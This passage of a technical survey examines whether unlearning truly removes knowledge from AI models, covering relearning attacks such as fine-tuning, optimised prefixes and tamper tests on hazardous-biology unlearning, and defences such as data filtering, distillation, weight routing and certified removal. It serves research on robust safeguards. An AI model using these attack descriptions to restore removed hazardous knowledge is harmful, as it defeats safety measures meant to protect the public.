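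Hu and colleagues suggest that what further training brings back depends on associations in the original training data. They made Llama-2-7B memorise lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then used unlearning to stop it producing the pair. Next they trained it on lists that ended at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". When the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, the model produced it in every test after 17 steps of this further training. When the pair had appeared three times, the model produced it in 23% of tests, and when it had appeared once, in none. Unlearning had made both names improbable but had left the link between them, so restoring the first name also restored the second.

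Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for image models. They analyse a simplified, linear model in which the erased concept occupies certain directions $C$ in the space of the model's inputs. Fine-tuning pushes the weights along its own directions $S$. If unlearning has completely cleared $C$, the push that falls back into it at noise step $t$ satisfies

$$\lVert P_C\,\nabla_W L_t \rVert \ \ge\ 2\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)\,\gamma}$$

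Here $\nabla_W L_t$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, $P_C$ keeps only the part of it in $C$, $\alpha_t$ is the share of the picture's signal left at that step, and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $S$ and $C$. They conclude that any overlap causes some return, but the bound supports less than that. Because $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap of any direction in $S$, it is zero whenever fine-tuning includes even one direction with no component in $C$, and the inequality then guarantees nothing. A weight change in $C$ also need not restore the particular concept that was erased. The analysis makes it plausible that unrelated training could disturb an erasure, but it can't predict how much will return in a real generator.

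A surprising explanation for language models is that the form of the training sentences affects how much returns. The developers of BLUR, the benchmark of paired questions, had concluded that training text brings back more when its subject is closer to the unlearned one. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that BLUR's training sets differed in size, so a model trained once through a larger set took more steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and compared the best result from each, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as much as text about Harry.

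They then tested whether the subject or the wording of the further training questions mattered more. They made Llama-2-7B unlearn ten TOFU authors and tested it on questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One set of further training data had other questions about the same authors. The second asked for full names in the same way, but for different authors. Across three unlearning methods, the second set always brought back more of the names. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set restored no names, even though it contained them in full, while training on the second restored names within a few steps.

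To find out why, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into its template ("The full name of the author is...") and its keywords, in this case the name. During unlearning, the loss rose faster on the template than on the name. The model had mainly lost the ability to begin the sentence, so any training that restored the opening also brought back the name. When they reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the loss rose about equally on both parts, and after 50 steps of unlearning, further training no longer brought back the names.

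This account fits some of the earlier results. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with first names, the relevant word was not enough to bring back the pair without familiar text around it. English text ending in "Anthony" brought back the pair in every test, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so in only 9% of tests, the same rate as gibberish.

The evidence that sentence form matters is strongest on TOFU, whose questions follow unusually rigid templates. Yoon and colleagues measure the similarity of two sentences by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, which captures grammar only crudely. BLUR's three Harry Potter training sets score 0.189, 0.177 and 0.182 against the test questions on this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, and these differences are too small to explain much. Form probably matters a great deal when the unlearned data all look alike, as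 customer records might, and less when they come from novels or scientific papers.

This finding is awkward for companies that sell fine-tuning. They can screen uploaded examples for forbidden subjects, but they can't reasonably reject a customer's questions for having the same grammar as someone else's deleted records.

### Testing for ordinary changes to the weights

A business may fine-tune a chatbot to answer in its house style, a hobbyist may train an image generator on holiday pictures, and a developer may update its own model every month. None of them is an attacker, but any of them could bring back unlearned content. A fine-tuning test is therefore also a test of ordinary use. In the notation used for the average leak, the developer would want to know

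$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\ \delta \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta+\delta,\ x)]$$

where $P$ is again the distribution of ordinary prompts and $Q$ is the distribution of changes that people make to the weights for their own reasons. An average-case test on the model as released sets $\delta$ to zero. That is appropriate only if nobody will change the model before using it.

A developer who keeps the weights private and sells no fine-tuning controls every change to the model. It can repeat its tests after each update and run them on the compressed version it serves to customers. A developer who publishes the weights can test only a sample of the likely changes before release. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible when a well-meaning user undoes the erasure by accident.

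Training on unrelated tasks and training meant to restore the forgotten content also need separate tests. Fan and colleagues found that NPO and similar methods generally held up better when models were retrained on part of the forget set, while RMU and similar methods held up better when models were trained for unrelated tasks. A model's resistance to jailbreaks was more closely related to its resistance to training on the forget set than to its resistance to unrelated training.

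## Does recovering the content prove that it was never removed?

Recovered content may have come from the attack instead of the model's weights. For example, a vector tuned to make the model output a phone number can itself encode that number. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some well-known tests may teach a model the knowledge they are meant to detect.

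### Can a prompt carry the answers?

Their main example is the optimised prefix from Łucki and colleagues, which raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 54%. The prefix had 100 tokens, and the model's vocabulary has about 32,000, so the prefix can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Picking one of four options takes two bits. The test has about 1,300 questions and the model got about 55% of them right, so Feng and colleagues put the information in those answers at

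$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

By this estimate, the prefix had just enough room for every answer the model got right.

The second figure is actually too high, which helps their case. Guessing already scores 25%, so the prefix would need to supply only the improvement. For four equally likely options, the least information that gives an accuracy of $a$ is, per question,

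$$2 - H(a) - (1-a)\log_2 3, \qquad H(a) = -a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

At 55%, that comes to 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits for the whole test. The prefix could hold roughly four times as much.

But having room for the answers doesn't mean that the prefix contained them. Łucki and colleagues tuned it on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. They didn't use the other questions in the search, so it had no answers to those questions to encode. The search did use the original model, which could answer many of them, by favouring prefixes that made the unlearned model's internal signals resemble the original's. But it compared the two models only on its few sample texts, and it is hard to see how that comparison could have supplied a thousand other answers. The prefix more likely helped in some general way, for example by making the model favour the kind of option that is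 usually right in this test.

Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment to show that a prefix can inject knowledge. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted to the questions. They tuned a prefix on the overfitted model using seven of those questions, then gave the prefix to a copy of the model that had never trained on the test. That copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

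Tuning may have put answers from the overfitted model into the prefix. But a small model may contain more knowledge than its multiple-choice score reflects, and a good prefix may just help it use that knowledge. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would tune a second prefix directly on the untouched copy. If that prefix also raised accuracy to about 54%, the overfitted model would have added nothing. Feng and colleagues report no such prefix, so the experiment doesn't establish that the first prefix injected answers. It does show that a prefix can add 14 points to the score of a model that has unlearned nothing. A tester who sees a similar rise in an unlearned model therefore can't assume that the attack has undone the unlearning.

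Feng and colleagues have stronger evidence on fine-tuning. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it had no knowledge of these authors to recover. Its accuracy on held-out questions still rose significantly, although the researchers say those questions were about different people. The training must have taught it something that helped on the test, such as the question format or patterns in the invented biographies. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, a tester could easily have mistaken the improvement for recovered knowledge.

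### Answers by letter and answers in words

The apparent recovery also depends on how the model has to answer. With an optimised prefix, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy when they took the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's choice, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer in its own words. Similarly, after fine-tuning, accuracy by letter tended to return to the original model's level, but accuracy based on the probability of each answer's full text did not, particularly for NPO.

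The answer format can even change which method looks better. Another test looked for the shortest added text that would make a model answer correctly, and counted a success if the text was short enough. When the model only had to prefer the right letter to the other three, RMU and NPO both lowered the success rate slightly. When it had to write the answer to a biology question, RMU lowered the rate, but NPO raised it above the original model's.

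A model that picks the right letter far more often than chance must be getting the information from somewhere, and if the attack didn't supply it, it came from the weights. Feng and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a high score on questions answered by letter can't show that the information is really present. But recognising the right answer among four is easier than stating it, and someone who wants to misuse the model needs it to state the answer. Testers should therefore use the format that reveals the most when checking whether information remains, and switch to the format an attacker would need when measuring what the attacker could gain.

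Feng and colleagues recommend that testers set an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may supply. A simple version already exists for recited text. It divides the length of the passage by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. If a ten-token prompt produces a 100-token passage word for word, most of the passage must have come from the model. This ratio is much less useful for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter.

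### Splitting the facts in two

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already designed a test to avoid re-teaching. They start with a strict definition of removal. Suppose that the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the final weights should look the same as they would in a world where the answer was 1949, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

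$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the model's knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger try to tell whether it is zero. They take a set of independent facts, apply unlearning to all of them, and split them at random into two parts, $T$ and $V$. Then they retrain the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. The retraining may undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it can't teach the model the facts in $V$, because the facts in $T$ give no clues to them. If the model scores above the guessing rate on $V$, the information must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

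Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on random wrong answers. They tested the model on the years of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge subjects grouped so that the groups shared little information, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates. Their filter kept only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for scoring. They presented the facts as plain sentences for unlearning and as multiple-choice questions for retraining and scoring.

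They report a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

The original model gets the same retraining, so any benefit from practice with the question format should affect both scores. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other knowledge by no more than 5%. Retraining brought back the years of events even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%.

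The recovery rate doesn't subtract lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge remains. For example, if the original model scored 75%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 66%. If random guessing would score 25%, the unlearned model would have kept 41 of the original's 50 points above chance, or 82%, which is still most of the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also checked whether their test can detect facts that are definitely still in the model. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Unlearning did not change the first half, so the information had to remain there. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on $T$ brought it back to 83%. This covers only one way of hiding facts. If a method hid each fact in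 a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others, which would then wrongly appear to have been removed.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) attributes the high recovery to the 5% loss that Deeb and Roger allowed. In its 50 unlearning runs, fine-tuning usually reversed the unlearning that occurred after general performance began to drop, while earlier unlearning lasted. If so, the 88% figure reflects how developers apply current methods, and it remains open whether gentler unlearning can remove information.

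The split test is still used. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that comparing methods by how far accuracy rises after retraining can mislead, because accuracy has less room to rise if a method lowered it less to begin with. The paper therefore compares models that had nearly the same accuracy before retraining.

### Invented facts may be easier to remove

Deeb and Roger's fourth set of facts consisted of randomly generated names and birth years, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. In an early version of the paper, they reported that retraining recovered these too. A reviewer's question led them to discover that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After they removed the duplicates, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

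A recovery rate below 35% may mean that almost nothing remained. Deeb and Roger ran the same retraining on a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. If the original model scored 95%, the recovery rate for this model would be 33%, even though it had no knowledge of the birthdays to recover. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers therefore seem to have removed most or all of the birthdays, though both had failed on facts from pretraining.

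This is a problem for benchmarks such as TOFU, where the model also learns the invented facts through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may change a model only superficially, in ways that a little more training can reverse. If so, an unlearning method could do well on TOFU and still fail to remove a real person's details, which the model learned in pretraining.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found a similar difference in two models that process both pictures and text. They taught the models invented identities and landmarks by fine-tuning, and compared these with real faces and landmarks. With identical NPO settings, performance on the invented material dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real material declined much more slowly. They also point out that a developer can undo fine-tuning without losing other knowledge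 by restoring the earlier weights. This isn't possible for a single fact learned in pretraining, because no earlier weights lack only that fact.

In both studies, the fine-tuned facts were also the invented ones, so we can't tell which property made them easier to remove. Such facts are not always easy to remove, since RMU failed on the birthdays and Hu and colleagues recovered a TOFU book title that nobody could guess. A failure on TOFU is therefore still informative, but a pass is weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge from pretraining.

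### Attacking a model that never had the content

The most direct way to measure re-teaching is to run the attack on a model that never trained on the content. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, did this with small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain from scratch. The forget set in their main experiment was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A model that had never trained on those pictures recognised about half of them, because it had learned what aeroplanes look like from other pictures.

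After unlearning, several models recognised about half of the forgotten pictures, so they appeared to match the retain-only model. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all the models further on the retain set, which included none of the forgotten pictures. Some unlearned models' accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the retain-only model's stayed at about 50%. All the models had received the same further training, so the difference must have come from what the unlearned models had kept.

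The choice of pictures mattered because the retain-only model recognised nearly all the aeroplanes when the forget set contained typical ones, so a high score after the attack was uninformative. When Siddiqui and colleagues added some of the forgotten aeroplanes to the further training, the retain-only model improved slightly on the others. This improvement directly measures how much the attack taught the model. The experiment is unusually clean, but it concerns small classifiers and individual pictures, and hazardous knowledge has no forget set so clearly defined.

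In other tests, a retain-only model recovers a great deal. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, made classifiers unlearn a whole category of pictures and then tried to restore it without any real pictures. They generated random vectors like those the classifier's last layer receives, picked the ones the classifier was least sure about, and trained that layer to assign them to the missing category. The table shows accuracy on the missing category for retrained models and four of the ten unlearning methods, averaged over ten categories from CIFAR-100, a standard picture collection.

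| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the category | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| Finetune | 0.1% | 33.5% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 35.7% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 61.4% |
| Bad Teacher | 0.0% | 97.1% |

The retrained models had never seen the category, yet they recognised nearly half of its pictures after the attack. They had probably learned enough about shapes and textures from the other 99 categories to tell these pictures apart. Without this comparison, all four unlearning methods would seem to have failed. The comparison gives strong evidence against Bad Teacher and weaker evidence against DELETE, and the averages show no retained knowledge for Finetune or SalUn. However, each of those two methods had a higher combined score for recovery and preserved accuracy than the matching retrained model in at least one category.

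A tester should therefore run every attack on a retain-only model as well. Siddiqui and colleagues state the condition for successful unlearning roughly as

$$\mathrm{Acc}_F\big(A(M_U, D)\big) \ \le\ \mathrm{Acc}_F\big(A(M_R, D)\big)$$

where $M_U$ is the unlearned model, $M_R$ the retain-only model, $A$ the attack, $D$ the data it uses and $\mathrm{Acc}_F$ the accuracy on the forgotten material that $D$ leaves out. The two attacks need the same data, budget and settings. If the attack involves a search for a prompt, the tester should repeat the search on the retain-only model, because a prompt tuned for one model may not suit another. The difference should also exceed the normal variation between training runs. Meeting this condition for one attack doesn't prove removal, since another attack might still separate the models.

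Dorna and colleagues apply the same idea to language models trained on TOFU. They retrain both the unlearned and the retain-only model directly on the forget set. This would teach the facts to any model, so they compare how fast the scores rise. On word overlap with the correct answers, many unlearned models improved faster than the retain-only model, which suggests that they had kept some of the facts.

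Retraining a large model is so expensive that a retain-only model, one trained without the content in question, is rarely available for testing pretraining knowledge. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) instead measure how consistently a model's internal signals change between a question that names a concept and the same question without the name. This measure separated Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models they tested. After unlearning, it also correlated with how well attacks worked, but the direction of the correlation depended on the attack, so the measure can't yet replace the attacks.

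Deeb and Roger's split is a more practical substitute when the facts are independent. A tester can also run the attack on facts invented after the model's training, as Feng and colleagues did with Phi-1.5, to see how much the attack improves scores when the model has no knowledge to recover. Neither substitute works well for a broad skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

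### Whether the model kept it and whether it can produce it

If a model trained only on the retained data recovers as much of the content as the unlearned model does, the attack is not evidence that removal failed. But that result doesn't show that the unlearned model can't produce the content. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can use the answer whether it stayed in the weights or the model relearned it from an hour of training on public textbooks.

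The same result can therefore support different conclusions about removal and ability:

| Unlearned model after the attack | Retain-only model after the attack | Removal | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the content | Does not | Some information remained | This attacker can obtain the content |
| Produces the content | Produces it equally well | No evidence that information remained | This attacker can obtain the content |
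| Does not | Does not | Weak evidence of removal | This attack failed, but another might work |

Conclusions about an attacker's ability to obtain the content hold only if the attacker didn't already have it. Tuning a prefix on a model that has memorised the whole test requires the answers, and someone who already has them gains little from getting the model to repeat them. An attack that uses general biology texts is different, because anyone can find those texts and they don't contain the answers. A tester who wants to show that an attacker could obtain the content should therefore report what the attack supplied, what resources it required, and how much of the output was new.

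Deeb and Roger likewise match each measure to a threat model. They use accuracy on held-out facts to test whether information remains in the weights. They suggest counting the training steps or examples needed to make the model useful again to test whether someone with a small budget could do it.

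## Does any method hold up under the strongest tests, and at what cost?

Developers can filter content out of the training data instead of removing it from the model afterwards. This produces something close to a retain-only model, and filtered language models have withstood far more fine-tuning than models treated after training. But filtering can't help a model that has already been trained, so researchers have also looked for other ways to get the same result.

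### Leaving the content out

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove hazardous biology. The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for technical terms on a list that a language model compiled using WMDP's biology forget set. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then rates the remaining documents, and the filter deletes those rated as probably hazardous. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

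The stricter version of the filter skips the classifier and deletes every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set, including many harmless documents. Even the classifier is imprecise. When it catches 98% of the hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flags are harmless, as Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering*. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless found no loss of ability outside biology.

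They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on hazardous-biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this as models protected by existing methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal signal on forbidden subjects. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged.

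One attack did raise the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 questions to tune changes to the models' internal signals, and the models then did surprisingly well on other multiple-choice questions. The attack failed when questions came without answer options, so it may have taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests, as the prefix in Feng and colleagues' experiment may also have done.

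Ten thousand steps is a lot for this research but not for an attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but they expect good training text to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

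Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without such knowledge.

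### Copying the behaviour into a new model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues began by showing how little a model's outputs can reveal. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

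A developer can suppress the content with an ordinary unlearning method and then distil the result, which means training a new model to copy the first model's outputs. The new model learns the useful behaviour, but the suppressed knowledge hardly appears in the outputs it copies. Lee and colleagues attacked distilled models with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning on the forget set, trying several learning rates and judging the models by the most successful one. In some cases, the distilled models relearned the content almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

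Distilling into an entirely new model costs a great deal, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ are the weights after ordinary unlearning, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. The suppressed model then serves as the teacher that the damaged one learns to copy. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, this matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

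Those results come from small models that had learned Korean or multiplication, which may be easier to separate from a model's other knowledge than hazardous biology. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used the open-weight model Gemma-2-2B and a milder setting. Relearning slowed, but the model lost 4.9 points on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this result to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. A developer with a larger budget could test that explanation. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so unlearning first would add little to their costs.

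### Confining the content to removable weights

Another approach lets the model learn the content but tries to confine it to known weights. In gradient routing, the developer reserves some weights for the unwanted subject, lets text on that subject change only those weights, and deletes them after training. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a similar idea to memorised passages.

Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Training on biology articles updated only a small set of reserved weights. They switched those weights off for some of the other articles so that the model learned to work without them. They trained on most non-biology articles in the ordinary way, because in practice some would contain biology that the labels had missed.

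After deleting the reserved weights, the researchers fine-tuned the model on biology until it did as well on the subject as a model trained on unfiltered data. This took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data, while a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. The original training set contained roughly 137 million tokens from biology articles (about 3.7% of 3.7 billion), so the model with deleted weights needed about two thirds of that amount and the RMU model less than a tenth. This is strong evidence that deletion removed much more than RMU did.

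The method slowed general learning by 5% to 6%, but it worked well even when labels were missing. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model retained only as much Spanish from that text as an ordinary model would learn from about a million tokens. Once the reserved weights specialised in Spanish, they seem to have also absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled text.

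*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, gives a model a separate module for each subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, so a developer could switch a module on for approved laboratories and delete it from a public release. GRAM needed no more training compute than an ordinary model, although the modules increased the active weights in part of each layer by up to 10%. It resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did and better than an unlearning method applied afterwards.

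But that attack used only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that both GRAM and filtering became more robust as models grew. Part of that trend may be because the attack stayed the same size while the training sets grew. They haven't tested how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, affects the separation.

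These methods must begin before the model has learned the content. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method meant to move hazardous knowledge within mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts that the model uses most heavily for hazardous text compared with ordinary text. During further training, hazardous text changes only the copies, and the model learns to process ordinary text without them. The developer then deletes the copies and suppresses what remains of the hazardous knowledge with a light round of RMU.

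Jin and colleagues tested whether the removal lasts by fine-tuning the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions that excluded the life sciences. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
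| Fine-tuned with the copies attached, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Fine-tuned after deletion and RMU | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the fourth row, because ordinary RMU rose to 78.3% on Qwen3.5 after the same fine-tuning. But that row describes a developer who fine-tunes the model before deleting the copies. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies, so the last row is the relevant one. On two of the three models, fine-tuning after deletion brought accuracy back to within 0.3 points of its level before the RMU step. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning reversed the RMU step but not the deletion.

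REX still did better than RMU alone on all three models, although only by about 5 points on Gemma 4. Before any fine-tuning, REX had lowered the models' MMLU scores by 4 to 6 points, mostly in biology and health. The comparison also used harmless fine-tuning, whereas someone trying to restore the knowledge would train on biology.

### Training against the attack

A developer can also simulate relearning during unlearning and train the model to withstand it. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, do this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which solves

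$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is a loss that is low when the model has unlearned the forget set, $\ell_r$ is the loss on the retain set, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The inner step looks for the change $\delta$ to the weights, no larger than $\rho$, that does most to undo the unlearning. For small $\rho$, the first term is approximately

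$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert$$

so training also lowers the slope of the forget loss. On a flat stretch of that loss, a small change to the weights makes little difference. The extra cost is a second gradient calculation at each step.

Fan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on as few as 20 to 60 forget-set samples could reverse ordinary NPO, and that SAM made unlearned models more resistant on both WMDP and MUSE. But SAM's formula covers only changes up to size $\rho$, and an attacker can keep training beyond that. When Lee and colleagues extended their attack from 40 steps to 500, SAM lost much of its advantage, as did RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's internal representations of the unwanted content.

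TAR, the method that largely withstood fine-tuning in Che and colleagues' comparison, simulates whole fine-tuning attacks during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, found it robust to a wide range of the 26 fine-tuning attacks tested on biosecurity knowledge. The paper also reported that TAR's robustness was uneven against LoRA-like fine-tuning and against some learning rates not used in its training.

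Qi and co-authors later re-ran the attacks on TAR and RepNoise with different random seeds, software, learning-rate schedules, prompt templates or training data, and overturned conclusions from the original tests, according to *A Few Steps Further* (2026). An attacker can make any of those changes without special skill. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to researchers using different attacks, threat models and measures. It provides a common set of nine attacks, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models.

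Che and colleagues found that TAR damages fluency, which may explain some of its resistance to attacks. TAR also takes a lot of compute and is delicate to train, so O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

### How developers train robust image erasure

Adversarial training for image generators, as in AdvUnlearn and STEREO, repeats two steps. An optimiser searches for an input that still makes the model draw the erased concept. The developer then trains the model to treat that input as if it meant something else, and the search starts again on the changed model.

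The search takes the most computing time because the optimiser should judge each candidate input at many noise levels. AdvUnlearn saves time by using one random sample per step. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested how using fewer samples affects the search. They searched for inputs to partly erased models and scored how closely the resulting pictures matched a description of the concept. The average score was 26.2 with 100 samples, 25.0 with 10 and 23.8 with one. A search with fewer samples therefore finds poorer examples of the concept, and training against them is likely to leave more of the concept in the model. Their method, S-GRACE, uses one sample but keeps the search close to the concept's meaning in the text encoder. It scored 24.7 and erases a concept in four minutes.

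Robustness also depends on the target the developer chooses. *AEGIS* reports that the model responds differently to "nudity" than to "erotic" or "sexual", so steering it away from the first word leaves much of the concept recoverable. In its tests, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from a model unlearned with AdvUnlearn in 64.8% of attempts. When the researchers replaced the single word with an optimised vector near the centre of the group of related meanings, the rate fell to 5.6%.

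VisualErase, which did best against the seven attacks described earlier, needs no search for adversarial prompts. Xiang and colleagues add noise to a picture of the concept and train the model to predict

$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}_t = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t\, z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy picture, $z^{\text{ref}}$ is an edited version without the concept, in compressed form, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the weights of picture and noise at step $t$. If the model subtracts this prediction, it gets the edited picture instead of the original. The training set can be small: 50 pairs for Taylor Swift's face and 109 for nudity.

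Xiang and colleagues measured picture quality after Van Gogh's style was erased. They used FID, which measures how far generated pictures are from real ones, so lower is better. The original model scored 14.0, AdvUnlearn 14.1, VisualErase 14.7 and STEREO 15.8. An overall score like this can miss specific damage, since STEREO's models drew unrelated concepts recognisably far less often in Lu and colleagues' tests. Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiments with harmless fine-tuning didn't include any of these three robust methods, so they don't show whether such erasures would survive it.

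### What certified removal guarantees

The methods so far rely on tests, and a stronger attack could always change the result. Certified removal comes with a proof that covers every attack. In the definition that Guo, Goldstein and co-authors introduced in 2019, an unlearning procedure achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified removal if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

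$$\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta' \in S] + \delta$$

As before, $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ the retain-only model, and the probabilities are over the randomness in training and unlearning. Here $\delta$ is a small probability, not a change to the weights. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, unlearning and retain-only training produce exactly the same distribution of models.

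The set $S$ could contain every model from which a certain attack extracts a certain phone number. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is negligible and the attack works on 1% of retain-only models, it can work on at most about 1.1% of unlearned ones, whatever access or budget the attacker has. The guarantee also covers attacks that fine-tune the model, provided the attacker uses the same data and method on unlearned and retain-only models.

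The second inequality shows why the guarantee covers the influence of data, not what a model can output. A retain-only model can still produce the content, as CommonCanvas did with Mickey Mouse. If 99% of retain-only models draw him when prompted, at least 90% of certified models must do so. The certificate also covers only the records in the forget set, not copies of the phone number elsewhere in the training data.

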